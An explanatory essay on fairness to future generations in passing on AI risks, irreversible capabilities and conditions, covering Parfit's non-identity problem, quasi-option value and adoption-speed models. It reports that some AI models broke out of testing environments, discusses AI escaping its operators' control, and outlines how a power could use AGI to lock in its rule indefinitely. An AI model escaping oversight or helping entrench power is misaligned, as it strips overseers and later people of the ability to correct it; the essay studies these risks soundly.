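# Fairness to future people in passing on AI risk and irreversible capabilities

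## The question and the ideas it depends on

Intergenerational justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy about what people living at one time owe to people living at another. Older work in the field concerns savings, natural resources and population. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave the first systematic account of duties to future people within a theory of justice, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit showed how hard it is to say whom a long-term policy harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* traces most of the present debate to these writers. Advanced artificial intelligence adds a new case, in which people now alive may pass on dangers and capabilities that nobody can later remove.

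Suppose a government has to decide whether to permit an AI system that can do scientific research with little human supervision. Its advisers expect the system to speed up medicine and make energy cheap, probably making people a century or two from now much richer. They also think the system might escape its operators' control, or give a small group a lead that no one could afterwards overturn, and either would leave later people permanently worse off. But if the government refuses, later people would get the cures and cheap energy late or not at all, and so would sick and poor people living today. How large a chance of permanent loss may the government accept, on behalf of people who cannot be consulted, for the sake of a probable gain?

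A generation here means all the people born within a stated span of years, and "later generations" are those whose lives do not overlap with the lives of people now alive. The restriction matters because someone born in 2200 can do nothing to the ministers who sign a permit today, while a fifteen-year-old can join a lawsuit, vote in a few years and outlive them.

### How later people differ from contemporaries

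When a chemical firm wants to build a plant beside a town, the residents can object, bargain for lower emissions, take jobs at the plant, and sue if it contaminates their wells. People ordinarily make a risk fair, or at least fairer, in these ways, but later generations can't use any of them.

Living people have a permanent power advantage over remote future people, whereas the balance of power among contemporaries can shift from one decade to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a present policy on natural resources can leave later people with an inadequate range of options, unless they have the technology to adapt and can afford to use it. Later people cannot affect the welfare of anyone now living. At most they can go against wishes that people leave behind, as when heirs ignore a will, so they have very little to bargain with.

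Generations that never meet do not trade or cooperate with each other. Some philosophers, including the Belgian theorist Axel Gosseries, have instead explored indirect reciprocity, the idea that a generation that inherited roads, vaccines and courts from its predecessors owes comparable things to its successors. This gives people a reason to pass something on, but it offers less guidance about AI. No earlier generation handed over anything much like it, so it is unclear how much the present generation owes.

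The lack of exchange and of mutual power matters because some theories make one or the other a condition of justice. On David Gauthier's view, roughly, justice is a bargain for mutual advantage, which excludes people who can neither help nor hurt the living. The will theory of rights, associated with H. L. A. Hart, has a similar result because it gives a person a right against someone only if he can demand or waive what the other owes him. Under the rival interest theory, which Joseph Raz defended, a right needs only to protect an interest of the person who has it, and future people will certainly have interests. The will theory has difficulty with infants, who cannot demand or waive anything, since few people think infants have no rights. A will theorist can reply that parents act for the infant. The question is then whether anyone could act in a similar way for people not yet born, and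 several of the proposed laws on future generations would create an office to do so.

Future people also cannot consent to the risks passed on to them, whereas a patient's consent is much of what justifies a dangerous operation. They take no part in present politics, and some theorists argue that existing institutions systematically favour present interests, a tendency they call structural presentism. The usual substitute for consent is to consider what later people would agree to if asked, but hypothetical agreement binds people less firmly than real agreement, and the answer depends heavily on how one describes the people agreeing.

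Compensation fails for a different reason. A firm that poisons a well can pay for a new one, but by the time a harm from today's AI reaches people in 2200, everyone who caused it will be dead. A fund set aside for the victims would have to survive until then and be able to replace what they had lost. If the harm is extinction, there is nobody to compensate. The system's benefits don't reliably compensate later people in advance either, because most of the wealth they would inherit along with the risk arrives only if things go well. People who live in the bad outcome suffer the loss without the gain, and they have no fortunate counterparts from whom they could claim compensation.

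People deciding now also know little about those for whom they decide. They cannot identify any future person as an individual, and they can usually assign only probabilities to the effects of a long-term policy. But Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen observed that some predictions become safer the further ahead one looks, such as that a given policy will have changed or a given resource will have run out. Similarly, a safeguard with a small chance of failing in any one year is more likely to fail at some point in three centuries than in three years. People today can therefore have a fair idea of what people in 2200 will need, and of what may have failed by then, without knowing who those people will be.

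Future people differ from contemporaries in that present choices determine whether they will exist, how many there will be, and who they will be. Decisions about the long run change who meets whom and when they have children, and so which children are born, even when no one intends this. The European Commission found that Erasmus, the European Union's student exchange scheme, may have led to more than a million births since 1987. Most of those people would very likely not exist if at least one of their parents had stayed at home. An AI system that changed where people worked and lived would affect who is born on a much greater scale. A person born afterwards could hardly say that the decision to permit the system had made her worse off, since without it she would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

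These differences give living people both the means and the motive to take too much. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the result the "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes modest benefits for itself while the harms accumulate for all its successors. Gardiner's pattern develops slowly, through many small gains. A single decision to permit a dangerous AI system could cause much of the harm, leaving later people less time to notice the pattern and break it.

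### Risk, capability and condition

The government in the example could pass on three different things by granting the permit, and people often treat them as one when they argue about "AI risk".

A *risk* is a chance of harm. If the system has some chance of escaping control during the next fifty years, people born in that period inherit that risk even if the system never escapes. A risk can also end before later generations are born, for example if engineers find a way to make the system safe.

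A *capability* is something that an AI system, or a person using it, can do. (Welfare economists use the same word for what a person is really in a position to do or be; this report uses "real opportunities" for that meaning.) Suppose an AI system finds a cheap way to alter viruses, and the method spreads. Later people then have a power that some may use to make vaccines and others to make weapons. Harm now depends on what they choose, so they bear part of the responsibility, but the generation that released the method has forced that choice on them. A capability also creates new risks for as long as it exists, because each new group that acquires it may misuse it.

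A *condition* is a state of affairs into which later people are born, such as a settled distribution of power. A bad condition can hurt them without any further accident. In a speech in Geneva on 19 November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that five technology companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (The Straits Times, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*). This may be an example of such a condition, but the companies' share could shrink as quickly as it grew. It would be lock-in only if they could use their position to preserve it, and the figure alone is not enough to establish that they can.

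The distinction affects what a fair government would do. It can deal with a risk by making the harm less likely, perhaps by requiring more tests before the permit takes effect. Testing the system's obedience does little about a capability, since the virus method is dangerous even if the system that found it behaves perfectly, so the government has to consider who gets access. With a condition, the main task is to keep it possible for later people to change it, for example by preventing any one firm from controlling all the machines on which a rival system could run. The government may need to do all three for a single permit.

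### Welfare, catastrophe and Rawls's apparatus

Saying that later people might be "worse off" requires some measure of how well off they are. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for the person who lives it. Two clerks on the same salary can differ greatly in welfare if one has a bad back and no friends. Similarly, an AI system could raise incomes but lower welfare if the extra money came with constant surveillance. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of good things such as health and knowledge. The disagreement matters more over long periods because later people may want things that nobody wants now.

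An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A disaster that kills a great many people is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors can rebuild. It is also possible for one to involve few deaths, for example if a government used AI to make itself impossible to remove and held all later generations to much poorer lives than they could have had.

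Rawls's *original position*, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is an imagined meeting at which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it, including their wealth, talents and generation. Flatmates do something similar when they set the rent for each room before drawing lots. Nobody proposes a very low rent for the big room with the balcony, because somebody else may draw it. To apply this to the permit, we ask what a person would accept if they might turn out to be either the minister who signs it or a child born two hundred years later. This is the best-known way to make up for the absence of real consent.

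Rawls's bargainers do not know their own aims, so he has them bargain over *primary goods*, the things that anyone would want whatever else they wanted. These include basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Primary goods suit the intergenerational case rather well, because living people know so little about the tastes of their successors. But people with equal primary goods can differ in welfare. The clerk with the bad back may have as many primary goods as his colleague and still be worse off.

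*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst position is best. Suppose a traveller with a flight to catch can take a bus, which usually needs half an hour but three hours if the motorway is blocked, or a train, which always needs fifty minutes. If the worst position means the longest possible journey, the train is the maximin choice. Rawls has the parties in the original position reason in this cautious way, with the worst position being that of the worst-off group in a society. He gave dealings between generations a separate rule, the just savings principle, rather than simply extending the resulting principle across time.

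Whether maximin favors refusing the permit depends on what counts as the worst position and on whether the rule may take probabilities into account. If granting the permit risks permanent ruin and refusing it only slows progress, maximin favors refusal. But if refusal also carries a small chance of ruin, from a pandemic that the system would have helped to stop, the worst outcomes of the two choices may be equally bad. Maximin would then rank the choices equally, however probable each outcome is.

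### Why the question is pressing in 2026

In June 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel also found AI advancing faster than scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. Over the following months OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, announced that some of their models had broken out of testing environments. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague who remained at the company estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within ten years, as The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reported. His figure is one person's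 judgement, but it shows that some of the people building AI think they are imposing a risk of this size.

In a speech on 7 September, Türk called for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety of AI, agreed red lines and independent verification, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). A week later he sent an open letter to states and AI developers. According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, he acknowledges in the letter that AI already benefits billions of people, but warns that humanity is "on the cusp of irreversible change" that will affect generations to come. He asks governments to verify what AI systems can do, and to require companies to report serious incidents and examine how their products affect human rights. Two days before the letter, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on the industry to pace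 its own progress. Türk welcomed that proposal but said self-regulation was nowhere near enough.

Türk comes closest to the question of fairness when he writes about the young. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) quotes him as writing that people now entering adulthood will inherit the consequences of these decisions "without having a say in them". This is strictly true of later generations but overstated for young adults, who can vote and protest in many countries and some of whom work for the companies concerned. Türk says the living owe it to the young to decide openly, with humility and with the rights of the young in view. A government could do all of that and still either grant or refuse the permit, because a duty about how to decide does not determine how much risk of permanent loss is too much.

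## What makes a risk or a capability irreversible

A change is irreversible to the extent that later people cannot undo it with the resources they could spare. This depends on which options they still have and what it would take to recover the ones they lost. For example, a town that drains a marsh and builds on it can flood the land again, but it has to buy out the homeowners first, and some of the birds may never return.

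*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, including political, legal and strategic costs as well as physical and financial ones. For example, a ministry might easily be able to turn off the AI system that pays pensions, but have nobody left who knows how to pay them without it. Whether people can bear the cost of reversal also depends on how well off they are. A rich country could replace a ruined power grid in a few years, while a poor one may never manage it. When a decision turns out badly, the people living with the outcome have the most reason to undo it, but are likely to have the least to spend on doing so.

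### From an off switch to extinction

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers and sells access to it can withdraw the model in an afternoon. This kind of release is about as reversible as any, though people may come to depend on the service. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that once secondary schools use language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

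Publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. The developer can delete the original but cannot recall the copies. A government could ban possession or restrict sales of the chips that such models need. This would deter casual users but do little to stop a criminal group that already had the weights and the chips. The harm a copy can do may still shrink over time. A model that finds flaws in the banking software of 2026 is much less dangerous once the banks have repaired them. A model that helped people make biological viruses would probably stay dangerous for longer, because human bodies are harder to repair than software.

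If thousands of engineers know how to train a model with a dangerous ability, destroying every copy of the weights only delays the ability's return by the time it takes to train another model. A widely known method is therefore more durable than any one file, although using it takes more money and skill than running an already trained model.

Lock-in of power differs from these cases because the obstacle to reversing it is other people. A population may be physically able to replace its government, but the government can punish the attempt, and AI may let it do so without relying on soldiers who might refuse to fire. How hard the lock-in is to reverse then depends on how severely those in power can punish people who try.

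Human extinction is irreversible for the generations who would otherwise have lived, because nobody would be left to undo it. Another civilisation might still arise on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, though estimates of how likely this is are guesses. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Even if no intelligent life evolved on Earth again, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around a half.

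How hard a change is to undo is separate from how bad it is. The published weights of a harmless spelling checker are as hard to recall as those of a model that can design weapons.

### The value of waiting to learn

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) why irreversibility matters even to someone who does not mind risk. They considered decisions such as whether to build on wild land when nobody knows how much people will later value it wild. Building now gives up the chance to act on what people learn later. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year and called the resulting reduction in the expected benefits of development the "irreversibility effect".

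Suppose a government could deploy an AI system now for an immediate benefit of 10. Later, the system would bring either a further benefit of 20, with probability 0.7, or a loss of 40, with probability 0.3. If nobody could withdraw the system, the expected value of deploying now would be 10 + (0.7 × 20) − (0.3 × 40) = 12. If the government instead waited one period, learned which result to expect, and deployed only if it was good, the expected value would be 0.7 × 20 = 14. If it could deploy now and withdraw the system on bad news, it would get the immediate 10 plus the expected 14, a total of 24. Being unable to withdraw the system therefore lowers the expected value of deploying now from 24 to 12, which makes waiting the better choice.

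A government that overlooked the chance to learn would expect a gain of 12 and deploy. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, gives the algebra behind this mistake. If the government cannot learn, it should deploy at once when the immediate benefit is above zero, because the later prospects are also favourable on average. If it can learn, the immediate benefit has to exceed the expected loss from being stuck with a bad system, 0.3 × 40 = 12, and here it is only 10. Graham-Tomasi calls this increase in the threshold the quasi-option tax. It differs from the value of the information, which is only 2, the difference between the 14 from waiting and the 12 from deploying without learning.

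The example is fairly sensitive to its numbers. With the same payoffs, waiting is better only if the probability of the bad result is above 0.25. The example also assumes that the government learns for certain whether the result would be bad. If its tests caught only some bad systems and it deployed every system that passed, waiting would be worthwhile only if the tests caught more than five in six bad systems. If no finding could change the government's decision, the prospect of learning would give it no reason to wait.

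A government can often deploy an AI system to a limited extent. Graham-Tomasi proves that when additional land development brings diminishing returns, a planner who expects to learn more later never develops more land at first than one who does not. The planner who expects to learn develops strictly less if they might discover something that would make them want the land back. For AI, developing less at first would mean a limited release.

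These sums add up benefits and losses as though one person received them all. Suppose instead that living people get the immediate 10 and later generations get everything else. Deploying now is then worth 10 to the living and 2 to later generations, while waiting is worth nothing to the living and 14 to later generations. The living have a reason to deploy even though the total favours waiting. A system that people could withdraw would give the living their 10 and later generations their 14, so in this example both would gain from making the system easier to withdraw.

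### How fast to adopt a technology that may be irreversible

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman extend the argument from one decision to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A "disaster" may occur, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Each sector already using it then has some chance of being unable to switch back. The damage grows with the quality of the technology, since people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system. Society begins with an estimate of the probability of disaster and lowers it as time passes without one.

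For illustration, they assume an initial 20 per cent probability of disaster and, if a disaster is going to happen, an expected wait of 20 years. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage in each sector would be between one and five times its output. On these numbers, society's estimate of the risk falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40.

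The best adoption path is slow at first and then speeds up. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent a year, it takes almost 60. The more promising technology reaches full use later because faster improvement makes a disaster worse and puts more of the technology's total benefit far in the future, where a few years' delay now makes little difference to it. The same formula implies that no sector should adopt the new technology for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case, or the first nine in the faster one, so adoption of the more promising technology starts earlier.

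Private firms in the model adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use sector by sector or, where that is impractical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They warn that the results depend on their assumptions. One of these is a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, which gives a harm a century away less than 2 per cent of the weight of the same harm today. Harm to people born after 2126 therefore adds very little to the model's case for going slowly.

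Another assumption is that society learns simply because time passes, however little it uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and argues that many harms appear only in use. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) builds a two-period model in which the chance of detecting a harm equals the extent of adoption. If people can reverse adoption, the chance to learn favours adopting faster, sometimes even for a planner who expects somewhat more harm than good. If they cannot, a planner who expects a net benefit should adopt more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, while one who expects a net harm, and would otherwise not have adopted the technology at all, may have reason to adopt a little to find out.

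In the earlier example, the two sides disagree about how much a small release reveals about a large one. If only deployment reveals the result, a government that waits learns nothing, and deploying a period later is worth only 2. A trial at a tenth of full scale would be worth 13.8 if it were certain to reveal the result, which is more than the 12 from full deployment. But if a tenth-scale trial had only a one-in-ten chance of revealing a bad result, as in Gans's model, small trials would do poorly, and the best plan would be to deploy at eleven-twelfths of full scale, for an expected value of about 12.1.

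Gans is mainly thinking of job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which people can still respond to once they notice them. His argument is much weaker for an existential catastrophe, because the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can expand a technology but never scale it back, where both expansion and the passage of time produce information. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm than society does or stand to gain more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator does best with an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns. In the model, a firm that expands more slowly than the cap allows does society no harm, because everyone can still avoid the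 levels it has not reached.

The speed limit gives society the best guaranteed expected payoff when the regulator does not know how the firm is learning or which of the motives allowed by the model it has. That payoff averages good outcomes with bad ones and discounts later periods, so the theorem does not guarantee any particular generation a minimum.

### Whether people can lose a capability

People sometimes lose abilities their predecessors had. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this could happen with nuclear weapons. Making them depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people cannot fully write down, such as a welder's ability to tell that a joint is sound. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented"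 in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them in part.

Their evidence includes the Manhattan Project. In The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

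Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in the 1960s in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified information. They produced a design, which suggests that knowledge of how to design a bomb is easier to recover than one might hope. But they did not have to machine the parts or make the bomb explode, and those steps require much of the tacit skill.

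The argument from tacit knowledge fits software badly. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as information that people can store and copy by impersonal means, "such as in written documents or computer files". A model's weights are a computer file. Someone who downloads them has the working product and needs only a machine to run it on, not the skill that went into training it, whereas someone who reads a weapon's blueprint still has to do the engineering. Shu and Wei similarly contrast AI, which people can copy and use cheaply, with earlier dangerous technologies that needed large plants and specialised staff.

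The ability to train new models could more plausibly be uninvented. Training them takes experienced engineers and very advanced chips, so if AI companies closed and their engineers retired, a later group might need years to catch up. Unreleased weights can also disappear if the developer deletes them and nobody has stolen a copy. So a government that wants to spare later people a dangerous capability has a much better chance before the weights are published than after.

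### Lock-in of power and values

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that lasting lock-in is possible in their 2022 essay *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do any mental work a person can. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This definition covers a regime that keeps itself in place, and also an event that settles a later result while much else continues to change.

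Writing for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill takes up their argument and starts from the reasons rulers have so far failed to control the distant future. They die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, and they cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. A dominant power with AGI might overcome these limits. It could train a system to understand and enforce a constitution, put the police and army under that system's control, and store copies in several places in case one was destroyed. To guard against drift, it could periodically reload the original system to check later versions. Rulers might also extend their own lives, or design AI citizens who approve of the regime and so need little monitoring.

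None of this has to be ready at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its position for ten years, uses that time to make itself very likely to last another 20, and then uses those 20 years to prepare for 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to leave the Earth for good.

Nearly all past regimes have fallen or changed beyond recognition, but MacAskill argues that the causes of such change could stop. Death might no longer remove rulers, a world that had already made all the major inventions would have no new ones to disrupt it, and a single world power would have no rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely. Much of this requires people to align an AGI precisely with a set of rules and keep it aligned for centuries, which nobody yet knows how to do. The rules would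 also have to be clear in situations their drafters never imagined.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts an earlier version of the argument. He thinks lasting lock-in would need one power with stable values to take over everywhere. The only route he finds remotely adequate is "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, and he thinks foom is unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in about a billion years, so its rule would not last forever.

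For later generations, though, lock-in can be irreversible even if it lasts far less than a billion years. Suppose that a regime has a 10 per cent chance of failing in each of MacAskill's doubling periods. It would have a better than even chance of lasting through the first six, or 630 years. Its eventual collapse would be little comfort to someone born in the third century of its rule. Hanson's doubt about whether such a power would arise matters much more to that person than his point about aliens.

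### Permanent benefits and the options lost by refusing

Some irreversible changes are good for later people. The eradication of smallpox is one, and few would want it to be easier to undo. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as the aim: a state that wanted to disarm for good would dismantle the institutions and give up the skills behind its weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. Later people would lose the option of keeping those weapons, but they would also be free of a threat to many more of their options.

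People who lock something in usually believe that it is good. As MacAskill observes, leaving the future open can look reckless to anyone who fears that fascists might one day take over, but a fascist regime could reason the same way about liberals. He proposes aiming for a state of the world that keeps many possible futures open and allows many moral views to flourish, which he calls "viatopia" in *Better Futures* (2025). A cure for a disease fits this aim easily because later people can decline to use it, but a constitution that an AGI enforces, however good its contents, fits only if it lets later people change it.

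Refusing to build a technology can also close options. Some people who would have benefited will die during a delay. A country that holds back may leave the lead to a less careful rival, which could then entrench itself. Enforcing a worldwide ban for centuries might take so much surveillance and power that the ban itself became a form of lock-in. Skills also fade, so a society that stopped training AI researchers and later changed its mind might no longer know how to build AI or make it safe.

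The example of the government that waits leaves all of this out, because it assumes the system will still be available once the result is known. If the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime were more than one in seven, the expected value of waiting would fall below 12, and the government would do better to deploy at once.

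## Whether a risk can wrong people who do not yet exist

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision can wrong people who would not have existed without it. A firm that dumps solvent in a river wrongs the people downstream by leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and people usually object to long-term dangers on the same ground. But if a government permits an AI system and people suffer as a result in 2300, those people would probably never have been born had the government refused, so the decision may not have left them worse off.

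### Parfit's argument

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, sets out the difficulty with a case he calls the Risky Policy. A community has two energy policies to choose from, both completely safe for at least three centuries. It chooses the one that makes people slightly richer over the next century but involves burying nuclear waste where earthquakes may eventually happen. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease. They feel nothing until it kills them at about age 40.

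The argument that the community did nothing wrong has six steps:

1. If a person's parents had conceived a child more than a month earlier or later than they did, that child would have been someone else.
2. A policy that changes how people live changes when they have children and with whom, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have been born under the other policy.
3. The people whom the radiation kills have lives worth living.
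4. A life worth living is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing.
5. The Risky Policy is therefore worse for nobody.
6. A choice that is worse for nobody cannot be wrong.

Parfit accepts that the policy is worse for nobody, but he rejects the final step because he thinks the deaths are plainly a bad effect.

A child conceived even a few seconds later would almost certainly grow from a different sperm. In his earlier essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which took television off the air an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He also asks how many people could truly claim that they would still have been born if nobody had invented railways.

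People can deserve blame for a harm that turns out well, but the community's case differs from Parfit's example of this. In the example, a careless driver causes a man to lose a leg, which saves the man from conscription and death in a war a year later. The driver is still to blame, but he could not have known about the war, whereas the community knows that its victims would not otherwise exist. The community also cannot have ignored their refusal, because nobody could ask them. If they learned the facts, they would regret dying young but not the choice of policy, because they would be glad to be alive.

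An AI permit could work the same way. Suppose the system takes over most office work within ten years. An accountant who would have stayed in Leeds moves to Lisbon and has children with someone she meets there, while her old neighbours, now working a shorter week, have their second child two years sooner. Nobody alive in 2300 would have existed if the government had refused the permit. If the system then fails and cuts many lives short, its victims cannot say that a refusal would have been better for them.

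The argument does not cover every danger. Anyone already conceived when the minister signs the permit can complain in the ordinary way. Parfit also describes a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later. He assumes, generously given the two centuries, that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked, so the technician harms them in the ordinary sense. An engineer who skips a safety test on an AI system already in use may also harm people who would have been born either way, at least for the first few years.

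### What each reply gives up

David Boonin accepts the whole argument, including its conclusion that it would not be wrong to choose a policy that kills tens of thousands of people in the distant future for a slightly higher standard of living. He admits that this is hard to believe, but compares it with failing to give money that would save a distant child, which most people think is permissible. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) answers that this comparison concerns how much sacrifice morality can require. But the argument is supposed to hold even when the safer choice would require no sacrifice, and in that case its conclusion seems plainly false.

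Parfit's original solution was to judge outcomes without asking whom they are worse for. In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), the chapter that introduces the problem, he describes a 14-year-old girl who has a child and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child with a better start. To explain why she should have waited, Parfit proposes a principle, Q: if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, the outcome whose people are worse off is worse. Q counts against the Risky Policy and, if the same number of people would live either way, against the AI permit.

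Parfit also believes that such choices are just as objectionable as if they were worse for particular people. He imagines two medical programmes. In one, doctors treat pregnant women to prevent a handicap in 1,000 children a year. In the other, they advise women to delay conception by two months, so that 1,000 healthy children are born each year in place of 1,000 different children with the same handicap. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. Other philosophers give more weight to the first because it helps particular children who would exist anyway. On their view, an AI disaster would count for more if it struck children now at school than if it did the same damage to people in 2300.

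Q has two limitations. It applies only when the same number of people would exist in either outcome, and an AI system that changed family life would almost certainly change how many people were born. Also, a community that violates Q makes the world worse without wronging anyone in particular, so it is less clear that the objection is about fairness, which concerns what people owe to each other.

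Parfit came to think the impersonal form of Q was a mistake. In the 2017 paper, he proposes the Wide Principle, which holds that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have, even if the alternative would have benefited different people. The Risky Policy may be good for those it kills at 40, since they owe their lives to it, but the safe policy would have been much better for the people who would have lived instead. Accepting this requires believing that causing someone to exist can benefit them even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Parfit had earlier rejected principles of this kind because they seemed to favour a vast population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one with excellent lives, but he later thought one version could avoid this.

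Someone who wants to argue that a risk can wrong future people can appeal to their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that future people will have rights once they exist, and that acts today can frustrate the interests those rights protect. This is enough to answer the common objection that people who do not exist cannot have rights. If a walker leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, he has violated that child's rights.

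The walker could have spared the child by burying the glass, but nobody could have given the victims of the Risky Policy a full life, because they would not have existed under the safe policy. One can still argue that creating people with a right nobody can fulfil is wrong. Parfit replies that the victims might waive the right. He recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive.

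A person can be glad to be alive and still have a complaint about the choice that led to their existence. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not have existed without the contract and may prefer its life to none, but it surely has a complaint against its parents for signing.

Parfit has a better argument against relying on rights alone. Jane has a disease that will kill her at about 40, and any child of hers would inherit it. Ruth has a similar disease that kills only males. She could pay for a treatment that would guarantee her a daughter, but she saves the money, takes a one-in-two chance, and has a son. Jane's child and Ruth's son have the same lives and the same rights, yet Ruth's choice is more objectionable because she could have had a healthy child instead. A theory based only on the rights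 of those who will actually live cannot explain why having a better alternative matters. A community choosing an energy policy is in Ruth's position, as is a government deciding on a permit.

Some philosophers attach the rights to a group or a role. Campos (2018), in *Intergenerational Justice Today*, gives the example of a teacher, who has duties to future students whoever they turn out to be. A generation could have rights in the same way. But it is individuals who fall ill at 40, and they may want to know what was owed to them.

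Meyer and Roser, in *Enough for the Future*, instead change the definition of harm. On their threshold notion, an action harms a person if it causes her to fall below the level of well-being she ought to have, which requires no comparison with a life she would otherwise have had. The result depends heavily on where one sets that level. If it includes a normal lifespan, the Risky Policy harms everyone it kills at 40.

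The threshold notion alone misses some obvious harms. A thief who steals a rich man's new convertible leaves him above any sensible threshold. Meyer and Roser therefore combine it with the ordinary notion, so that an act harms someone if it either puts her below the threshold or makes her worse off than she herself would otherwise have been.

On their view, nobody can complain on behalf of people who are above the threshold, even if better-off people could have existed instead. They discuss a woman who could take a three-month treatment before conceiving and so have a healthy child instead of a different child with a slight handicap. She may have good reasons to wait, but in their view she does not owe it to her child. Suppose the AI permit leads to a world in which everyone is comfortable but has half the welfare that other people would have had without it. If comfort is enough to meet the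 threshold, the permit has harmed nobody in that world, although halving the welfare of someone alive today would harm her.

### A damaged future and an empty one

An existential catastrophe can leave later people in a bad condition or leave no later people at all. If an AI disaster makes everyone in 2300 ill and hungry, they fall below any reasonable threshold of wellbeing and have a complaint. If it kills everyone in 2100, the people alive that year have as strong a complaint as anyone could, but nobody exists in 2300 to have one. A government that only wanted to minimise complaints might prefer quick extinction to a long decline, since the decline would produce more victims.

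In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to the question. On Scanlon's theory, roughly, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Finneron-Burns argues that extinction can be wrong in this sense only because of the suffering, early deaths and distress of existing people, and not because of the loss of future lives or of civilisation and intelligent life. Someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to reject a principle. Extinction caused by an AI system would still be a terrible wrong, because it would kill billions of people. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity could die out without anyone being wronged.

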